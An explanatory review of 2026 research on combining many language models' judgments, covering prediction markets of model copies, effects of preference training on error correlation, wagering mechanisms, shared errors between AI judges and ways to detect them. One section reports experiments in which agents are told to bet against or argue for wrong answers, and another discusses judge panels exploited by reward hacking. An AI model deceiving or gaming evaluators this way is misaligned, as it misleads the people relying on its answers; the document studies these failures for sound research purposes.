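Galanis's traders each had a different piece of the answer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite case, where the traders are copies of one model and see the same question. It used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Ten copies began with $100 each, traded for three rounds per question and kept their winnings over 50 questions.

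The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters by the effective-votes formula. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The market's accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% as the number of copies rose from 5 to 40. As with repeated voting, extra copies mostly confirm the answer the model already tends to give.

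The trading rule also gave copies undue influence. Each agent named an answer and stated its confidence, and if that confidence was higher than the price, the agent spent a share of its money equal to the difference. Suppose the price is 0.50 and an agent with $100 is 95% confident. It spends $45, which moves the price to 0.68. A second copy with the same opinion then spends $27 and moves the price to 0.76, although it has no new evidence. Under the scoring rule, the first agent would maximize its expected reward by moving the price to 0.95. That would cost about $230, but a second copy would then have no reason to trade.

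The agents nearly always stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, so the size of a bet was a poor guide to which agent knew more. A better trading rule might have helped. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) held an AI forecaster's predictions fixed and found that explicit rules for choosing trades and limiting their size improved the results, though its sample was modest.

### Does preference training make crowds worse?

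Developers commonly train a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to give the one people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after this *preference training*.

| Model | Error correlation before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

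The correlation between copies rose sharply in all three cases. The Princeton result is the least reliable because that model was close to guessing before the training, and guesses are only weakly correlated.

Begin and colleagues conclude that better-aligned models will make markets more uniform. But they did not run markets with the models from before preference training, and a higher correlation between copies doesn't have to make a crowd less accurate. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 70 questions out of 100 and 10% of the time on the other 30. One copy scores 66%, the correlation between copies is 0.60, and a vote of many copies scores 70%. If training makes the model always give its favorite answer, the correlation rises to 1. The vote still scores 70%, but it no longer beats a single copy, which now scores 70% too.

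Preference training would be a bigger problem if it made *different* models more alike. Begin and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.40 between models from four families, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model. They did not measure how alike the families were before preference training, so the cause of the 0.40 correlation is unknown.

Mixing Llama with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 raised the effective number of forecasters from 1.4 to about 2.3. Giving the Llama copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, but the increase could be due to chance.

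### Dishonest traders and dishonest debaters

Begin and colleagues also told some of the ten agents to work out the correct answer and bet against it. They compared the market with a peer debate in which the dishonest agents argued for the wrong answer.

| Dishonest agents out of ten | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

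Debate did better when at least half of the agents were honest, and the market did better when most were dishonest. Chance can't easily explain the gap with nine dishonest agents, but with one, the margins of error overlap. The paper also gives 67.6% as the market's accuracy with no dishonest agents, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

A market could resist liars because they lose money when they are wrong, whereas debaters face no penalty for misleading arguments. But the experiment did not isolate this cause, and the dishonest traders seem to have done a poor job of misleading the market. If nine agents that recognize the truth 70% of the time had reliably bet against the answer they believed, the market should have been right only about 30% of the time. Traders were prompted for a "predicted outcome", so some may have entered what they really believed. Debaters were explicitly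 told to argue for the opposite option, and this difference in wording could explain part of the market's lead.

In another test, dishonest agents skipped a bet whenever the price of the right answer was already above 0.65. With nine dishonest agents, this rule raised the market's accuracy from 58.4% to 75.2%. Begin and colleagues see this as evidence that the cost of moving a confident price deters manipulators. But the experimenters' program enforced the rule, apparently by using the answer key. The dishonest agents therefore stayed out when the market clearly favored the right answer and kept trading when it was wrong, which would make almost any market look better.

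All these comparisons used a small model and two-option questions, with only five trials of the market and three of the debate. They are weak evidence about how stronger models would trade, especially models that adapt their bets to others' behavior.

### Staking on a forecast

In a market, traders who arrive with more money have more influence. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose a system called WALLA, in which influence depends on how much better than the others a model expects to do on each question. It works in four steps:

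1. Each model reads the question and any private documents it has, then reports a probability and a stake.
2. The platform averages the probabilities, giving each model a weight proportional to its stake.
3. Once the answer is known, a scoring rule rates every forecast.
4. Each model receives its stake × (its own score − the others' score − c × its stake), where c is a constant that the operator chooses. A negative result is a loss.

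A model's report does not affect the others' scores, so the model can raise its expected payout only by raising its own expected score. The scoring rule makes that score highest when the model reports what it really believes, whatever the others do.

If a model expects to beat the others' score by A, a stake of w earns it Aw − cw² on average. This is largest when w = A/(2c), so the stake should be proportional to the expected advantage, and a model that expects no advantage should stake nothing. Luo and colleagues prove that reporting true beliefs and staking this amount is an equilibrium, so no model can expect to gain by doing anything else if the others do this. The proof covers both copies of one model with different documents and different models that disagree.

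Suppose one model has read a relevant document and puts the probability of an event at 0.90. Three others have not read it, so they report 0.50 and stake 0.01 each. A forecast's score is 1 minus its squared error, and c is 1/2. Under the informed model's forecast, its expected score is 0.91 and the others' is 0.75, so it stakes the difference, 0.16. The combined forecast is 0.84, compared with 0.60 for a plain average. If the informed model doubled its stake to gain more influence, its expected payout would fall to zero.

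Copying the informed model would not increase its influence in this example. Each copy's forecast would be compared mainly with the other's, so both would expect a smaller advantage, and together they would stake about 0.11 instead of 0.16. A manipulator willing to lose money could still gain influence by staking too much.

WALLA has two versions, which differ in how they score the other models. The first averages the others' scores, so it can pay a model that knows nothing. If two models with equal stakes report 0.20 and 0.80, a third that reports 0.50 scores 0.75 whatever the outcome, while the other two average 0.66. The second version scores the others' average forecast, which is also 0.50 here, so the third model gains nothing. Its drawback is that a model can sometimes earn more because a rival's forecast improved.

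### How well the stakes worked

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A small added network read each model's internal state and learned from past payouts how much to stake.

In one test, eight copies of a medical model answered questions about biomedical research, but only one copy could read the relevant abstract. The model alone was right 87.6% of the time with the abstract and 63.1% without it. The first version of WALLA was right 87.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a plain average, so the stakes made the group nearly as accurate as a copy that had the abstract.

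WALLA was less successful on a forecasting test that Luo and colleagues built so that the correct probabilities were known. Again, only one copy saw the evidence. The table shows how far the combined forecast was from the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Copies | WALLA | Plain average | Weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.7 | 33.0 | 44.0 |
| 8 | 16.0 | 38.9 | 44.6 |
| 12 | 24.0 | 40.8 | 44.6 |

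The informed copy's own forecast was off by 10.3. It always had the largest stake. In theory the uninformed copies should have staked nothing, but after training they still staked small amounts, so their combined influence again grew with their number. Weighting by confidence did worst because the evidence often made the right forecast less certain, which left the uninformed copies more confident than the informed one.

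When the four different models answered exam questions without private documents, WALLA beat a plain average on all three tests. It beat the best single model only on medical questions, by 81.2% to 79.8%. Overconfident models tended to stake too much. In an experiment where one model received a relevant abstract and another an irrelevant one, training the models to state their confidence more accurately raised WALLA's accuracy from 81.2% to 87.2%.

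### Mistakes that every trader shares

Both markets and WALLA reward a model for doing better than the others, so they can correct for unequal knowledge, as when only one copy has read the abstract. But if every model makes the same wrong forecast, there is no better forecaster to reward.

This can happen even when traders do not follow one another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether AI traders herd. In experiments by the Federal Reserve, they herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information, but another study found that models copied analysts' ratings included in their prompts. Relying on their own information does little to protect traders if they all have the same information or misread it in the same way.

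Shared mistakes can also make the payouts wrong. A market rewards accuracy only if someone correctly decides what happened, and developers have begun to use language models for this. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same search results and asked them to settle 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time, only one percentage point more than the best single model, and having the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%.

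If models like these settled a market, traders who misread the evidence in the same way as the models would be paid for their mistake and have more money to stake on the next question. Kota suggests accepting the models' decision only when all three agree with high confidence, and having people settle the rest. The models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those.

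## How can an observer tell evidence from influence without an answer key?

An observer who doesn't know the right answer can still find out what makes a group's answer change. Some tests hold the evidence fixed and change something that should not matter, such as the number of copies, the order of speakers or the traders' budgets. If the group pools evidence, its answer should stay the same. Other tests keep the members and the procedure fixed and add, remove or reverse evidence, which should change the answer. An observer needs both kinds, because a system that answers "true" to everything would pass the first kind while ignoring the evidence.

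### Five votes, four changes

In the earlier example of the copied model, A and its two copies share one signal for "true", while B and C each have a signal for "false", so the claim's probability is 0.30. The table shows how four changes affect four ways of combining the answers.

| Change | Majority vote | Average of the probabilities | Bayes' rule, treating every answer as independent | Bayes' rule, each signal once |
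|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | true, 3 to 2 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Add two copies of B | false, 4 to 3 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Give each copy of A its own signal, also for "true" | true, 3 to 2 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reverse B's signal | true, 4 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Reverse A's signal | false, 5 to 0 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Adding copies of B provides no new evidence, but it changes every result except the one in the last column. Giving A's copies new signals changes only the last column, because the answers stay the same.

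A single version of a test can miss the problem. Adding another copy of A would leave the vote at "true", so an observer who recorded only the winner would miss the change in margin. Reversing A's signal moves all four results in the right direction, so the vote looks responsive to evidence. Reversing B's signal should turn a probable "false" into a probable "true", but the vote is "true" both before and after. The observer therefore has to copy each member in turn, change each member's evidence in turn, and record margins or probabilities.

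### Order, repetition and budgets

The order of speakers can change the outcome of a discussion, but it makes no difference when members vote separately. Suppose the five models speak in turn, and each counts its own signal and every earlier answer as one vote each. The group will unanimously answer "true" if A and its copies go first, and "false" if B and C go first.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, ran this test on teams with two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. They changed only whether the stronger model spoke before or after the others. They measured influence by checking whose answer the team adopted on questions where the weaker and stronger models had disagreed when answering alone. When the stronger model spoke last, it had less influence and the team was less accurate. Prompting it to be less agreeable restored some of its influence and improved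 accuracy.

Changing the speaking order can also change members' roles. In *Everyone Contributes! Incentivizing Strategic Cooperation in Multi-LLM Systems* (2025), the same three models scored between 48% and 78% on MMLU depending on their order, but the last speaker also had more responsibility for the final answer. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six orders of three agents and found that the first speaker shifted attitudes early in the debate but hardly at all by the end, so an observer should compare final answers. Even if these match across orders, the group may have drifted toward an opinion the model already held.

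To test repetition, an observer can put A's message into the discussion a second time and see whether B and C change their judgments. Repeating it without naming a speaker shows whether the text alone is enough to sway them. A model can treat an exact repeat as suspicious, so the observer should also try paraphrases.

In a market, the observer can swap traders' budgets. Suppose A has $300, B and C have $100 each, and all three bet by the Kelly criterion. The price is 0.54. If A and B swap budgets, the price falls to 0.38, although nobody has learned anything. A swap between B and C would not change the price, because they agree. Budgets that traders earned through accurate forecasts contain information, so a fair test assigns budgets at random or swaps them between traders with similar records.

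Replacing a member is a less precise test, because the new member may also be more or less capable. Still, it shows how much a verdict depends on which models are on the panel. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared a panel of four judges from different model families with panels in which one judge belonged to the same family as one of the candidates. The verdict differed in 18.5% of comparisons.

Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so each of these tests needs an unchanged rerun for comparison, just as a debate needs a control run without peers.

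### Answers that outlast their evidence

A model that ignores evidence can still pass the tests that hold evidence fixed. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave AI agents biological data to analyze. Shuffling the data and renaming the identifiers left 98% of answers unchanged, the same as rerunning the task unchanged. But when the experimenters removed the evidence for the right answer, Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. Some agents reported that the data didn't support an answer but still gave the original answer. Reversing the evidence often didn't change the answer either.

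*From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that agents that use software tools were 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act when a decisive record was withheld, but they still acted in about half of the cases.

If a model gives the same answer after its evidence is removed, the answer may come from its training. Testing with invented facts rules this out. Bara, for example, used fictional companies and checked that the model could not estimate their revenue from their names alone.

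The Evidence Sensitivity Index in *BeliefShift* (2026) combines both kinds of test in one number. It is the share of conversations with new evidence in which a model changes its belief, minus the corresponding share for conversations with only conversational pressure. The index ignores the direction of the change, so a model that always moved the wrong way in response to evidence could get a perfect score.

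A short test can predict behavior in a longer task. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) changed which documents an agent saw in a set of five. The results predicted how much other sets of 45 documents would later sway the agent's decisions, though the test missed some cases.

### Why similar wording is a poor guide

An observer who cannot rerun the system might try to spot copies by their wording. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) weights messages so that similar ones share influence. The total influence of an attacker's near-copies stays below a fixed limit, however many the attacker posts. Among the five votes, A and its copies would share one vote, so B and C would outvote them.

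The method takes the measure of similarity as given. If B and C happened to phrase their answers alike, they would also share one vote, and the result would be a tie.

Bara tested a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations and counted each group once, and it failed badly. Rewriting the explanations of four reports in different words raised the number of groups by 1.43 on average, while basing the reports on four sources instead of one raised it by only 0.04. At every similarity threshold, the error rate was at least 85% for merging reports from different sources, for splitting reports from the same source, or for both. Bara deliberately chose misleading wording, so such a program may do better on ordinary reports.

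A record of which sources each model read is more useful, but it isn't enough. When Bara's pooling rule accounted for the fact that all the reports came from one memo, its 95% ranges contained the true figure 85–94% of the time. That share rose to 94–95% only when the rule also accounted for the model's tendency to misread the memo in the same way each time.

### False agreement between two judges

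Every intervention test can miss an error if all the members misread the evidence in the same way. The group's answer may be unaffected by copies and change with the evidence, yet still be wrong. In the simplest case, two judges accept the same false claim, so their agreement hides the mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this *false agreement* and measure it as a share of all false claims.

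Suppose the judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂. Score each judge 1 for accepting a false claim and 0 for rejecting it. The covariance of the two scores is the rate of false agreement minus p₁p₂. It also equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. Therefore

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5% of false claims (0.5% + 0.3 × 6.5%). That is about half of the better judge's errors, and someone who reviews only disagreements will never see them. If the errors were independent, only a tenth of the better judge's errors would stay hidden. At a correlation of 0.69, the highest these error rates allow, all of them would.

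### Catching judges in a contradiction

The formula needs an answer key, because calculating p₁, p₂ and ρ requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" with "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both judges accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The share of pairs on which this happens, the *consistency floor*, is therefore a minimum for false agreement.

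Suppose two judges assess 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one judge rejects the true claim. If both reject it, their verdicts are consistent but wrong, and without an answer key they look the same as correct ones. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on such a pair would turn the shared error into a shared success without changing any verdict, so no analysis of the verdicts can raise the floor.

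Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families. They took verdicts from the models' yes-or-no answers and from *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The table shows how much of the false agreement the floor caught.

| Source of the verdicts | Short factual statements | Questions about a passage | Whether one text implies another | Sentiment of film reviews |
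|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Answers, adjusted for a bias toward "yes" | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Probes (mass-mean) | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |

The floor worked best on models that answered "yes" too often, because they frequently contradicted themselves. The probes were more consistent because they had learned from both claims in each training pair. On questions about a passage, both probes got the whole pair backward in 73% of their false agreements, so the floor caught almost nothing. A low floor therefore doesn't prove that two judges rarely err together. The method also fails if both claims in a pair are true or both are false.

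A model's probabilities can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. In one comparison in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), giving a Llama model eight peers instead of four made its probabilities for a claim and its opposite more consistent but slightly less accurate.

The Dawid–Skene method cannot reliably estimate the maximum false agreement between two models. It infers accuracy from agreement, so it treats shared errors as correct answers. As a result, false agreement on film reviews exceeded the method's estimated maximum for about two thirds of model pairs.

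### Judges from different families

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors but had little effect on false agreement. The table gives the results for two kinds of probe.

| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Different families | False agreement, same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

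The formula explains why, since about half of the false agreement came from p₁p₂, which would remain even if the errors were independent. Two families also contained only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average, which made the mixed pairs look worse. Without these two models, mixing families lowered false agreement by 0.9 points with one probe and not at all with the other. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

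Accuracy also mattered more than independence when mass-mean probes were compared with the models' own answers. The probes had 9.1% false agreement, while the answers had 13.3% after adjusting for the bias toward "yes". The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors, so the improvement came almost entirely from making fewer errors.

### Finding the hidden errors

The consistency floor gives a minimum rate of shared error, but it doesn't identify the consistent mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the two models' internal activity to find these mistakes among the claims that both probes accepted. They also tried a simpler method that treats an agreement as suspicious if either probe only narrowly accepted the claim. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a random false agreement as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing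 would score 0.50.

| Method | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same dataset | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Detector trained on other datasets | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Confidence of the less certain probe | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The detector worked much worse outside its training domain. On short factual statements, reviewing the most suspicious 10% of agreements found 78% of the false ones when the detector had trained on similar statements, but 38% when it had not. In 67 of 428 tests with mass-mean probes, a detector trained on other datasets did worse than guessing. The confidence method needs no labels for the new claims, but the probes had to be trained on labeled data.

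Using a stronger judge was the best way to find the errors that two weak judges shared. Ranking the mass-mean probes' agreements by the logistic probes scored 0.90. A detector that used only the better model did slightly better than one that used both.

### What the judges' scores cannot reveal

Suppose five judges all give one reply two points more than another. The scores would be the same whether that reply is two points better or the replies are equally good and every judge gives two extra points for length.

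*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that this problem is general. Adding any amount to a reply's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. An observer who has only the scores therefore cannot identify an error that all the judges share, however many judges there are. The consistency floor avoids this limit only because the observer knows that exactly one claim in each pair is true, and the probes avoid it because they were trained on labeled claims.

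Disagreement doesn't reveal a common error either. Suppose each of five judges has an independent error with a variance of 1. Their average then has an error variance of 0.2. If they also share an error with a variance of 1, the average's error variance rises to 1.2, but they disagree exactly as much as before.

A shared error does more damage when a system uses the judges' scores to choose among many replies, because the system tends to pick replies that the judges overrate. If the errors are normally distributed with variance v, Afrin and Shihab calculate that the judges overrate the best-scoring of K replies by at most √(2v ln K) on average. With 32 replies, that limit is 1.2 points without the shared error and 2.9 points with it.

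### When agreement predicts correctness

Agreement can still be a useful clue to whether an answer is right. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 participants in a graduate computing course drew 50 answers per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The correlation between the share of answers that agreed and whether the most common answer was right was only 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA's four-option questions, but 0.31 to 0.59 on the AIME mathematics competition, where answers can be any whole number up to 999.

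The largest model was the most consistent but not the most accurate. On GPQA, at least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majorities were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and 36% of those majorities were wrong. In a smaller test of newer models, such majorities were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

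Ding also ran an intervention test by shuffling the answer options. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of questions, so some of its consistency came from the options' positions. Using a second company's model did not provide an independent check either. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong answer on ten of them. Their general preferences for particular options would explain only about five matches.

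How much agreement is needed to show that an answer is right depends on how widely wrong answers scatter. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) derive a threshold in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*. If no single wrong answer accounts for more than a third of a model's wrong answers, then none can make up more than a third of all its answers, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If all the wrong answers can be the same, even near-unanimous agreement doesn't show that the answer is right.

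They measured this scattering by drawing each of 1,050 charts in eight styles and asking three models the same question about every version. When the most common answer was wrong, it made up a median of two thirds to three quarters of the wrong answers, so a safe threshold would have to be higher than that. Measuring the scattering also requires an answer key, and a threshold from charts may not apply to other tasks. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own most common answers, its accuracy fell in all five runs.

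Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's data, stopping once a consensus had formed saved 60% of the samples without increasing the error rate.

### Checks from outside the group

Only information from outside the panel can expose an error that all its judges share. Another language model is a doubtful source of such information. Afrin and Shihab used two models from different families as outside judges, and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. An outside judge's own errors also distort the measurement. If the outside judge underrates a reply, the panel appears to overrate that reply. Two outside judges with independent errors would solve this in theory, but Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful guarantee in their mathematics test would have required about 100,000 pairs of replies, and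 they had 80.

*Settled forecasts* test the whole procedure, including mistakes that every member shares. If a group gives each of 50 unrelated events a 90% probability, about 45 should happen. If only 35 do, the group is overconfident. It may take years to learn the outcomes, and they are no use if the models that settle the questions make the same mistakes as the forecasters.

Running a program shows whether it gives the right output on the inputs tested, whatever the judges thought of it, but not whether it would on other inputs. A test that every program fails doesn't help either, as Afrin and Shihab found when their small model failed every set of coding tests.

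*Formal proof* is stricter because a proof checker verifies every step and rejects a false one no matter how many models endorse it. But someone still has to make sure the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask.

When no such check covers a whole answer, a judge can examine the step where the models diverge. Yang and colleagues built a system that finds this step and has another model compare the reasoning on each side. When the majority was wrong but at least one model was right, the system chose the right answer 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% on the American Mathematics Competitions. A majority vote would always fail in these cases. The comparing model was trained on problems with known answers, and it cannot choose the right answer if none of the models gave it.

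*A few labeled cases* can help with questions that an observer can't settle by computer or by waiting. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three people labeled 50 responses without knowing which model had written them or what the AI judges had decided. To estimate false agreement, an observer should have people label a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree, because disagreements already attract attention. If experts find no mistakes in 50 of these answers, the observer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is no higher than 5.8%. If they find none in 300, the limit falls to 1%.

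Finding as many errors as possible calls for a different sample. When Gorbett and colleagues ranked agreements by the confidence of the less certain probe, 23% of the least confident tenth were false, compared with 10% of all agreements. Reviewing that tenth first would catch more mistakes, but its error rate would overstate the rate among the rest.
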